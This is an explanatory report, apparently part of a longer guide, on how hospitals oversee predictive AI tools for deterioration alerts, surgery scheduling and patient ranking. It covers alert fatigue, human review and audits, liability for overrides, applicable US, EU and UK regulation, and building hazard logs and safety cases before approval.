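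### Alert fatigue and response capacity

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after too many false or useless ones. It has been documented longest for drug-safety warnings, which clinicians override between 46% and 96% of the time, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). A high override rate alone doesn't show that staff are careless. If 10 of 100 alerts are right and a nurse dismisses 90, the nurse may have dismissed the 90 false ones, or may have clicked at random and dismissed 81 false ones and 9 true ones. Telling these cases apart requires reading the notes for a sample of dismissed alerts.

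Alert fatigue may also make staff more inclined to override the next alert. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025 and found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to an intention to override. About 27% of the nurses tended to trust AI too much and 32% resisted it, so one training message would not suit both groups. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, at a single point in time, so it can't show that fatigue causes overrides.

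Even without fatigue, a nurse has time to check only a limited number of alerts, so a less sensitive setting can find more sick patients. Suppose a rapid-response nurse works a 12-hour shift, spends half of it with patients already known to be very ill, and needs 25 minutes to assess each new alert. That leaves time for 14 alerts. If the tool raises 20, of which 3 are true, and the nurse takes them in order of arrival, the nurse will reach about 2.1 true ones on average. If a higher threshold would produce 12 alerts with an average of 2.5 true ones, the nurse could assess all 12 and reach all 2.5.

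A hospital should count the staff available to respond to alerts before it sets the alert threshold. Average alert rates understate the staff needed because alerts bunch together, and several may arrive while the responding nurse is with one patient. Ranking alerts by risk helps, as does letting the nurse hand an alert to the ward team. If the hospital can't spare enough staff for even the most urgent alerts, the tool is not yet useful there.

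If half the alerts at the hospital in Mitchell's account are true, they are right far more often than the sepsis alerts in the validation studies described earlier, yet staff there still have trouble trusting them.

### Whether people can check every case

Supporters of case-by-case review argue that only the person at the bedside can notice what the record omits. Hart's patient is one example. Another comes from UC Davis Health, which tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told *Scientific American* that nurses spotted the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health dropped it after the pilot because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Average results can't settle the argument, because a check that helps only one patient in 1,000 may save that patient's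 life.

Critics reply that requiring a human check doesn't mean it will work in practice. People who review long runs of mostly correct outputs add errors of their own, and a named reviewer can give everyone else a false sense of security. In the radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. But the radiologists had only the same short descriptions and images as GPT-4, so the result applies to reviewers who know nothing beyond what the model is given, unlike a nurse standing next to a patient.

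Reviewing every AI output therefore makes the most sense for deterioration alerts, because someone has to examine the patient before treating them anyway. There is little reason to review every operation length and bed assignment, since these are numerous and rarely involve anything the reviewer can see. Hospitals can use people's time in other ways for these.

One option is to review only exceptions. Suppose the model from the earlier example makes 10 errors in 100 outputs, and a rule flags 20 outputs that contain 6 of the errors. The same imperfect reviewer catches 2.4 errors and wrongly changes 0.7 correct outputs, so errors fall from 10 to 8.3 with a fifth of the work. Good triggers for reviewing a predicted operation length include too few past cases, a wide range of likely lengths, and a large gap between the model's estimate and the surgeon's. The reviewer never sees the other 4 errors,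 which is a reason to combine this option with another.

Hard limits block certain actions even if the model recommends them or a tired reviewer would approve them. Oh and colleagues describe several at Changi. Patients carrying a particular drug-resistant bacterium can go only to designated beds or single rooms, and men and women don't share a room. The software never offers some combinations of patient and specialty ward, and includes certain others only when the hospital is nearly full. For operating rooms, a hospital might let software move a start time by up to 15 minutes but require a person to approve any cancellation. Hard limits prevent only harms that somebody has anticipated, and staff need a way to override them in an emergency.

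Sampling audits cover the outputs that nobody checks on the day. If auditors check 100 random outputs and find 10 errors, the true error rate is probably between 4% and 16%. Checking 400 and finding the same share of errors would narrow the range to between 7% and 13%. Of these methods, only audits can show whether the exception rule is picking the right cases.

A second model can check the first model's output for errors. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show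 which of the two additions helped.

It may also overstate how well second models catch errors, because the other models are unlikely to share the planted errors. If two duration models learn from the same late-logged exit times, both will overestimate, and comparing them will not reveal the error. A second model is more useful if it is trained on different data, or at least comes from a different supplier.

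### Learning from past overrides

*Learning from Disagreement* points out that most research that predicts overrides aims to suppress or audit them, and proposes that developers train models on overrides instead. This makes sense when an override reflects a fact the model lacked. But if the Texas hospitals had trained a model to imitate their surgeons' changes, it would have learned to book too little time. When the true answer is known later, as with operation lengths, the model should learn from that instead of the override.

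The form of the override affects how much a hospital can learn from it. *Learning from Disagreement* cites a study by Sivaraman and colleagues of intensive care clinicians using AI recommendations for sepsis, who ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it. An approve-or-reject button records only two of those responses. Choosing from a short menu of reasons, such as "patient already treated", "new information" or "no bed available", takes a few seconds and lets the hospital distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones that staff could not follow.

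Schedulers who rely heavily on a tool may also lose the skill they need to override it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that researchers had raised this concern only occasionally and had not systematically tested it over time. A low-effort precaution is to have schedulers estimate a few cases a week without seeing the prediction.

### Who answers for harm

Hospitals usually describe these tools as advisory. Kaiser Permanente told *Scientific American* that decisions remain with care teams, and Hart's hospital said that AI "supports, not supersedes" their judgement. On that description, clinicians are responsible whether they follow the tool or override it. That is hard to defend when policy requires staff to act on every alert, or when a nurse who objects has to defy a direct order.

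A fairer approach is to hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. Suppose a scheduler accepts a prediction that an operation will take 120 minutes, but it takes 200 and another patient's surgery is cancelled. If the scheduler had no sign that the case would run longer, the hospital should answer for the harm, because it chose the model and the decision rule. The supplier should answer too if it misstated the model's accuracy. But if the surgeon's office had phoned to warn of a difficult case and the scheduler ignored the warning, the scheduler shares the blame.

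Someone who overrides a tool should have to show that they had a sound reason at the time, regardless of the outcome. A nurse who examines a patient, records normal findings and dismisses the alert has acted reasonably even if the patient collapses six hours later. Dismissing the alert without examining the patient is unreasonable unless the nurse had ten other alerts waiting, in which case the hospital should explain why it set a threshold that produced more alerts than its staff could handle. Legal duties may differ from this standard, so both a lawyer and a clinician should review the hospital's policy.

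Blame also affects whether staff will override the software in future. When an override goes wrong, it is easy to identify who made it, while accepting a wrong output looks like normal practice. If managers investigate only harmful overrides, staff will learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them, whatever the effect on the patient. Managers should investigate just as often when someone accepts a wrong output and it causes harm.

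Punishment may not produce compliance. In the Romanian survey, the nurses most inclined to override alerts also felt least able to speak up in their teams. The survey can't show which came first. But a hospital will be slow to discover problems with its tool if nurses quietly dismiss useless alerts instead of reporting them.

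## Working out which laws and standards apply

The rules that apply to a hospital prediction tool depend mainly on what its supplier intends it to be used for. In the US, medical device law usually covers software that warns staff about a patient, but not software that helps run the hospital. It is unclear whether the law covers tools that decide which patient goes first, because they have features of both.

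### The administrative exclusion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software can count as a device. In December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, including software intended for "administrative support of a health care facility". The statute's examples, quoted in FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, include appointment schedules, admissions, business analytics, population health management and the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of care.

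The exclusion applies to each function of a product separately. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) gives the example of laboratory systems. Software that stores and displays test results is not a device, whereas a feature that analyses device data and flags an out-of-range value is. Similarly, device law can cover an EHR's sepsis alert but not its booking screen.

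The exclusion has two limits. The FDA can bring a function back under device law if it finds the function reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but it must follow a set procedure first. Software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device, also remains a device. In its two-paragraph discussion of administrative support, the FDA says it never regarded most of these functions as devices, but it does not mention software that ranks patients.

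### The four criteria for decision support

Software that advises clinicians can also fall outside device law if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains these criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the FDA intends to apply the law.

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing. A routine blood pressure reading is not a pattern, but a continuous series of glucose readings is.
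2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that the supplier meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the user which of the patient's data are missing or unexpected.

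However, an explanation isn't enough if the decision is urgent. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. For example, a nurse with a minute to respond to an alarm can't study a validation report. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

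The law firm Covington notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as a failure of the third criterion, which critics said had no basis in the statute. The 2026 version moved the limit to the fourth criterion, and in Covington's view this leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged. Neither version defines "time-critical". The best guide to where the line falls is a set of paired examples in the new guidance:

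| Outside the FDA's focus | A device the FDA will regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

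Each tool in the left column gives a single recommendation or estimate, but the third criterion normally requires more than one option. The FDA says it will not enforce device requirements against these tools if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tools meet the other criteria.

It makes sense to treat an alert as urgent, even if a supplier objects that a 24-hour prediction window leaves plenty of time to read the patient's record. The Yale comparison of deterioration scores showed that the actual warning is often much shorter than the window, and a nurse who receives an alert doesn't know whether the patient has 20 hours or 20 minutes.

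The FDA's reasoning is harder to follow in another example, where software uses daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure to predict that a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital. The FDA calls this time-critical without giving a time window, so suppliers can't assume that predicting further ahead would take an early-warning tool outside device law.

### Classifying three tools

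**A model that predicts how long operations will take** is administrative support if the supplier intends schedulers to use it to book operating rooms, so there is no need to check the four criteria. It still counts as administrative support if it uses medical facts such as the patient's age and illnesses, because the exclusion depends on the software's purpose.

Which laws apply can change if the hospital finds a new use for the same prediction. Jiao and Kannampallil's model updates its estimate every minute during surgery, partly from vital signs. While a coordinator uses the estimate to decide when to send for the next patient, that use is probably still administrative. If the supplier also promoted the model to anaesthetists for timing the last dose of a drug, that function would be clinical. It would fail the first criterion, because it analyses a continuous pattern of measurements,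 and probably the fourth.

An alert that predicts deterioration within 24 hours concerns a patient's illness, so the administrative exclusion doesn't apply and the four criteria do. Whether it meets the first criterion depends on its inputs. Vital signs from occasional routine checks generally pass, but in one of the FDA's examples, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration fails because the agency counts those readings as a pattern. Laboratory results and diagnoses from the EHR satisfy the second criterion.

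The tool is a device because it supports urgent decisions, whatever its inputs. The FDA states that software is a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports time-critical decisions. Replacing the alarm with a number on a screen might not change the tool's status, since the 24-hour cardiovascular tool in the table is a device even though it has no alarm.

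This reasoning does not depend on machine learning. Covington points out that the guidance does not address AI, even though the FDA announced it as being about AI. Software that adds up a NEWS2 score and pages a doctor therefore seems to be in the same legal position as eCART. A hospital should ask the supplier of any such tool for evidence of FDA clearance, or a written explanation of why the supplier thinks the tool doesn't need it.

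**A tool that ranks waiting patients for beds or surgery** looks administrative, because its output is a list that a bed manager or scheduler works through, and the statute mentions admissions by name. But the order of the list can determine who gets treatment in time. The classification is likely to depend on what the ranking is based on.

The exclusion probably covers a tool that ranks patients for surgery by how long they have waited and whether their operation fits a gap in the schedule, because this is close to appointment scheduling. It probably doesn't cover a tool that ranks emergency patients for intensive care beds by their predicted risk of dying, even if the tool is called "bed management", because that ranking is a clinical judgement about urgent cases. The FDA's nearest example is a stroke tool that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre, and the FDA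 treats that tool as a device.

The hardest case is a tool that ranks patients for planned surgery by their risk of getting worse over the next few months. There may be time to review each patient's ranking, so the tool could meet the fourth criterion if it shows its reasons. The third criterion is more of a problem because the FDA accepts a prioritised list of options for one patient, but its examples do not include a list that ranks patients against one another.

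The third criterion also requires the recommendations to go to a health professional, defined in the guidance as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. A nurse who manages beds meets this definition but a clerk who books surgery does not, so the same clinical ranking could lose the decision-support exclusion if it goes to the clerk. A hospital buying such a tool should get the supplier's classification in writing, along with the exact intended use it is based on, and ask a lawyer to check both against how staff will actually use the ranking.

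### Whether the exclusion is too broad

The argument for the exclusion is strongest for ordinary scheduling. Hospitals have long used averages and spreadsheets to book rooms, and it would be odd to require device review when a hospital replaces an average with a better one. Review would also slow down corrections. Without it, a hospital that discovers its model underestimates every operation by ten minutes can fix the model the same week. When an estimate is wrong, several people can usually notice the problem and limit the harm, such as the coordinator who moves a delayed patient to another room.

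But the exclusion also covers tools whose harm nobody can see at the time. The cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased against Black patients closely resembles two functions on the statute's list: population health management and the use of past claims to predict future use of care. The unequal overbooking that Samorani and colleagues studied clearly falls under appointment scheduling.

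The FDA's power to bring a function back under device law is a weak safeguard against such cases. The agency must first find serious health consequences, and longer clinic waits are unlikely to meet that standard even if they affect thousands of people. The supplier also controls the description of intended use that the classification depends on.

The exclusion seems reasonable for case lengths and reminder calls, but much less so for tools that choose between patients. Even if Congress doesn't change the law, a hospital can require the same evidence for a ranking tool as for a deterioration alert.

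### What US suppliers have to disclose

A separate set of rules covers transparency. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for EHR software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From 1 January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified products to provide users with information about any predictive tools they offered (ONC, 2023).

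Suppliers had to provide 31 facts about the tool, which ONC called source attributes and most people call a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is and is not for, and what data it was trained and tested on. The information had to be in plain language and available to users through a display or link. Suppliers also had to manage the tool's risks.

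Both duties end on 28 December 2026, when a new ONC rule, HTI-5, takes effect. ONC released the final rule on 26 October, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms the effective date, with three of the rule's amendments following on 1 January 2027. ONC had originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Vaidya's (2026) *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* reports that the final rule removes only 14 and revises another seven. However, ONC kept its plan to drop the model card.

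ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

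Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but argues that the main readers were hospital committees. The committees used the cards to decide whether to approve a tool, and could later check the tool's performance against the supplier's promises. A large majority of the public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some made the same point about committees.

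ONC's argument that relies on the FDA is weakest for scheduling. A supplier that wants to keep its decision-support software outside device law still has a reason to publish the software's inputs and validation results, because the fourth criterion for exclusion depends on them. A time-critical alert is a device, so the FDA can demand evidence about it. A model that predicts missed appointments is neither decision-support software of this kind nor a device, and after 28 December no federal rule on certification or devices will require its supplier to explain it.

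The rule against discrimination doesn't fill this gap. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find patient care decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. When the health department issued the rule in 2024, it listed patient scheduling among the administrative uses that this duty doesn't cover. The general ban on discrimination still applies to scheduling, but a hospital can hardly check a model for discrimination without knowing what inputs it uses.

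Hospitals should therefore save a copy of every model card in their EHR before the duty ends. For new purchases, Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the contract and requiring them again with each model update. This will be harder for small independent hospitals, which have little power to change their EHR supplier's standard contract.

State laws add duties that vary widely. A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. A separate Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review its output. Neither law has much bearing on a model that only predicts how long an operation will take. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI that influences important decisions, including access to healthcare, but in 2025 postponed its start date. States keep amending these laws, so a hospital's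 lawyer needs to check the current text before each approval.

### The European Union

The EU regulates the same tools through two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, which includes predicting disease. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A tool can be high-risk either because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use.

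A deterioration alert is likely to count as high-risk by the first route. Under the device regulation's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess devices in class IIa and above, which makes an AI tool in those classes high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can avoid some device requirements, but it has to show, among other things, that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

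The second route is Annex III, which lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An AI tool that decides which emergency department patients a doctor sees first is therefore high-risk, even if its supplier calls it a queue manager. The Act exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Scoring individuals by their predicted health probably counts as profiling.

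It is less clear whether Annex III covers a tool that ranks patients for planned surgery. This isn't emergency triage. Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but patients on a waiting list have usually been found eligible already. The tool may still be a medical device if it ranks patients by clinical risk.

A procedure-length predictor normally falls outside both routes into the high-risk group. However, Annex III includes systems that allocate work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits, so a scheduling tool could be high-risk if a hospital uses predicted speed to decide which surgeon or nurse gets which list.

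Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital, as the "deployer", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give a patient fluids, had the competence but could act on it only by defying an order. A hospital in the EU that gave its nurses no authority to pause a sepsis protocol would struggle to show that they were its human overseers.

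Article 26 also requires hospitals to follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and monitor how it works. If they believe the system presents a serious risk, they must tell the supplier and stop using it. They must tell staff about the system before introducing it. For uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, hospitals must also inform patients, and public hospitals must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These last two duties do not apply to a deterioration alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

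As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its high-risk rules to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A hospital should take its deadline from the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, because many published summaries give the original dates. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a delay in the AI Act doesn't allow a supplier to sell an uncertified alert.

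### The United Kingdom

England has safety standards for health software that apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management.

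This approach deals with scheduling tools better than the US one. A model that predicts the length of operations is not a medical device in either country. But if an English hospital's booking system relies on it, the safety officer can record "patient fasts all day and surgery is cancelled" as a hazard and ask what controls it. Some purely administrative software may fall outside the standards, so the officer should record the reasons for any decision not to apply them.

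Having separate standards for manufacturers and hospitals also makes sense. A manufacturer can test whether its model handles missing data, but only the hospital knows that one nurse covers three wards at night. A hospital that builds its own model is also the manufacturer, so it has to meet both standards.

Medical device law also applies. In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and its manufacturer must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A deterioration alert would normally count as a medical device, and a ranking tool might if it ranks patients by clinical risk. The regulations derive from older EU directives, which put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers assess it themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.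 Until it does, registration may mean only that the manufacturer has declared its own product compliant, so a hospital should ask which class the tool is in and who assessed it.

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers of devices used in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Manufacturers depend on hospitals to tell them when an alert fails, because often only the hospital will know that a patient deteriorated without an alert.

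## Assembling the safety evidence before approval

A tool can comply with every applicable law and still be unsafe at a particular hospital, so each hospital has to judge the tool's safety for itself. It does this using an approval file, the set of documents a committee reads before staff start using the tool. The hospital will need the file again when the supplier updates the model, or when a patient is harmed and someone asks why the hospital approved the tool.

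### What goes in the approval file

The table shows what a file might contain for a tool that predicts how long each operation will last and how late each subsequent patient will enter the room. The hospital is invented and has ten operating rooms, each with three planned operations a day.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Booking planned adult surgery one day ahead. Not for emergencies, children or comparing surgeons. |
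| Local accuracy | Mean absolute error of 41 minutes on 2,400 recent operations, compared with 50 for the EHR. Estimates 3 minutes too short on average. Separate results for long operations, rare procedures, new surgeons and patient groups. |
| Silent trial | 1,200 operations over eight weeks. Predictions arrived on time for 97%, and staff could not see them. |
| Hazard log | Each way the tool could harm a patient, with a control and the proof that it works. |
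| Staff role | Schedulers may lengthen any booking but must give a reason for shortening one. The coordinator reviews late lists at noon. |
| Fallback procedure | Average past times for each procedure. Staff have practised using them for a day. |
| Monitoring plan | What the hospital will measure, how often, and which results would make it suspend the tool. |
| Owner | The medical director of the operating rooms, who can suspend the tool without asking a committee. |

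The file should state limits on how the predictions may be used, because staff tend to find new uses for any number they can see. For example, a hospital that approves predicted surgery lengths for booking rooms has not checked whether they rank surgeons fairly by speed.

A hospital can also refuse a use that the supplier intended. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes such a refusal by the University of California, San Francisco's health system. An electronic health record tool predicted missed appointments partly from patients' ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked the patients most likely to be absent. Clinicians decided that this might harm patients, so the health system chose to offer flexible appointment times, video visits, and help with transport or childcare instead.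 The approval file should therefore list every input the tool uses.

Some patient groups will be too small to test. If a hospital does 1,500 operations a year and 4% of the patients need an interpreter, it has 60 cases to check. If the tool's errors vary as much as those in Rosenthal and colleagues' Pennsylvania study, the average error for 60 patients is uncertain by about 12 minutes either way. The file should state that the tool's accuracy for this group is unknown, because readers may take a blank entry to mean that someone checked and found no problem.

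Hospitals usually spread responsibility for these checks. Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it. The most common were a committee for predictive AI (66%) and department leaders (60%). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* recommends three layers of oversight: the staff who use the tool, a team that monitors its risks, and internal auditors. It is useful to have several groups review a tool, but one named person needs the authority to switch it off when no committee is meeting.

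### A hazard log for an operating-room delay predictor

Each entry in a hazard log covers one way the tool could lead to harm. It gives the cause, the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the hospital does to prevent it, and how much risk remains. Likelihood is most useful when stated as a number of patients, because committee members may mean very different things by "low".

One hazard is that a long operation overruns and the day's last patient, who has fasted since the night before, has surgery cancelled. The invented hospital runs 200 lists a month. Suppose its model's estimates are more than an hour too short in 9.7% of cases, as they were in Pennsylvania. The chance of an underestimate this large for at least one of the first two operations on a list is 1 − 0.903², or about 18%, which is 37 lists a month. If one in five of those lists ends in a cancellation, about 7 patients a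 month fast for surgery that is then cancelled.

The log should also give the figure for current practice. The Pennsylvania EHR's estimates were more than an hour too short in 13.8% of cases, which by the same arithmetic gives about 10 cancellations a month. A committee that saw only the tool's figure of 7 might reject a tool that would reduce cancellations.

One control is to ask the surgeon for an estimate whenever the model has too few past cases to learn from. Such operations accounted for 22% of Pennsylvania's total and about half of the model's large underestimates there. But if surgeons corrected half of those underestimates, cancellations would fall only from about 7 a month to 5.5.

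The hospital therefore needs a control for the day of surgery too. At noon, the coordinator reviews every list that is running more than 45 minutes late and looks for another room for the last patient on it. If this prevents two in five of the remaining cancellations, about 3 a month are left. Even when there is no other room, a patient whose surgery is cancelled at noon can eat more than three hours earlier than one who hears at 15:35.

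The next table gives this hazard and two others in the form a committee would see.

| | Last patient cancelled after fasting | Patient eats too soon before surgery | Staff rely on old predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model underestimates a long operation | Staff let a patient eat because the tool predicts a late start, but the room is free early | The data feed stops overnight and the screen still shows yesterday's estimates |
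| Severity | Moderate: a second fast and later treatment, with more danger for patients with diabetes | Very high: stomach contents can enter the lungs under anaesthesia | Moderate: several lists may overrun on the same day |
| Likelihood without new controls | About 7 patients a month | Rare, but nobody has measured it | About 3 days a year, based on past failures of the feed |
| Control | Surgeon's estimate for operations with little history; noon review of late lists | Fasting times depend on the earliest possible start, and the tool cannot change them; the anaesthetist asks when the patient last ate | Software hides estimates more than 12 hours old and shows past averages |
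| Proof that the control works | Replay of last year's lists; count of noon decisions and cancellations in a pilot | Attempts to change fasting times through the tool; audit of patients' actual fasting times | IT staff cut the feed to a test system while schedulers build a list |
| Remaining risk | About 3 patients a month | Very rare, but just as severe | Less accurate bookings for a day |

Many hospitals score a hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The cancelled operation might score 15 (3 × 5) and the patient who eats too soon might score 5 (5 × 1). A committee that dealt only with the highest scores would neglect the hazard that could kill someone, so any hazard that could be fatal should have a tested control, whatever its score.

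An audit is weak evidence that a rare hazard is under control. If auditors check 100 patients and find none who ate too late, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the software has no way to change a fasting time is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many patients the auditors check.

The log should also cover harms that fall mostly on one group. Scheduling software may put the operations with the least predictable lengths at the end of the day, so that they don't delay others. Patients with several illnesses often have less predictable operations, so they would be last more often and have their surgery cancelled more often. The hospital could limit how often one patient can be put last or cancelled. To test that limit, it could rerun last year's lists with the limit in place and compare cancellations between groups.

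### Turning the hazard log into a safety case

A safety case makes a specific claim and explains why the evidence supports it. For the invented hospital, the claim might be that booking planned adult surgery with the tool is at least as safe as booking it with the EHR's estimates, in these ten rooms and with the current staff. It rests on three narrower claims, each linked to an entry in the log:

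1. Fewer patients lose their surgery after fasting than before. The evidence is the replay of past lists and the cancellations counted in the pilot.
2. The tool can't cause a patient to eat too soon before surgery. The evidence is the software test and the audit.
3. Staff can run the rooms safely when the tool fails. The evidence is the exercise with the data feed cut.

These three claims support the main claim only if the log contains every important hazard. The people who write a safety case usually want the hospital to approve the tool, so a separate reviewer should check for missing hazards. In this example, that reviewer should notice that none of the three claims covers the patients with several illnesses who keep ending up last.

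A safety case fails if nobody has tested its controls. The figure of 3 cancellations a month assumes that the noon review prevents two in five cancellations. If the coordinator is too busy to do the review, the figure returns to 5.5. Laverty and colleagues' pilot of reminder calls showed that this is a realistic risk. The calculation also assumes that the two controls fail independently, but on a day when half the office is off sick, there might be nobody to ask for the surgeon's estimate or review the late lists.

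Staff checking is an especially weak control on its own, because schedulers often can't tell from the record that an estimate is wrong. To measure how well it works, the hospital can put 20 wrong estimates among many correct ones in a training copy of the booking system and count how many of the wrong ones a scheduler changes. If the scheduler changes 6, the hospital has to explain in the safety case what would protect patients from errors like the other 14. Any correct estimates the scheduler changes also count against the control.

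Evidence from another hospital can also mislead, even when it makes a reasonable first guess. All the cancellation figures above start from Pennsylvania's results. Suppose that 40% of the invented hospital's operations have too little history, instead of 22%. If the model's accuracy on each type of operation stays the same, its estimates will be more than an hour too short in 12.8% of cases instead of 9.7%, and there will be nearly 10 cancellations a month before any new controls. After the silent trial, the hospital should replace Pennsylvania's figures with its own and check that the evidence comes from the version of the model it is about to use.

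### Voluntary guidance

Safety standards in England require a hazard log and a safety case, but US hospitals mostly rely on voluntary guidance. The best known is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance explicitly covers scheduling and other administrative tools as well as clinical ones.

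The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals test tools on local data, document their risks, decide who is responsible for monitoring them, and keep the hospital's board informed. These steps cover much of the approval file, but the guidance doesn't call for a hazard log, a safety case or a fallback procedure. A hospital could therefore follow it and still have no proof that anyone controls the risks it has listed.

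The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking a tool more often if it is close to care decisions and could do harm when it performs poorly. They say hospitals can check tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" only periodically. A delay predictor's errors can leave a patient fasting all day, even if the tool seems administrative. A hospital should base the frequency of checks on the tool's hazard log, not on which department uses it.

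CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks in May with worksheets, examples and baseline controls for putting the guidance into practice. Days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the same ideas. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it certifies a hospital's arrangements for managing AI and does not validate individual tools. A certified hospital therefore still needs an approval file for each tool.

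CHAI also publishes a tool for sorting AI products into low, medium and high risk before a hospital buys or deploys them. CHAI (2026) describes the third version, released in September, as a starting point that does not replace a full risk assessment. The work group that wrote it tested it on examples including patient scheduling.

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) shows how the second version rated products. It classed scheduling as medium risk for its distance from the patient because scheduling affects access to care indirectly, which seems sensible. On human oversight, a product was low risk if a relevant expert always reviewed its output before anyone acted on it, medium if review was optional, and high if nobody reviewed it. This rating depends on whether a review happens, not on how many errors it catches. A hospital could therefore lower its delay predictor's risk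 rating by having an expert scheduler approve every estimate, even if the scheduler had no information the model lacked.

CHAI's more detailed advice is mostly about clinical tools. The testing frameworks CHAI listed in July 2026 included one for sepsis prediction but none for scheduling. One of the pre-deployment measures in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis is the rate of an outcome with the model divided by the rate without it. A hospital can't calculate this ratio from a silent trial, so it would need results from a pilot or another hospital's trial.

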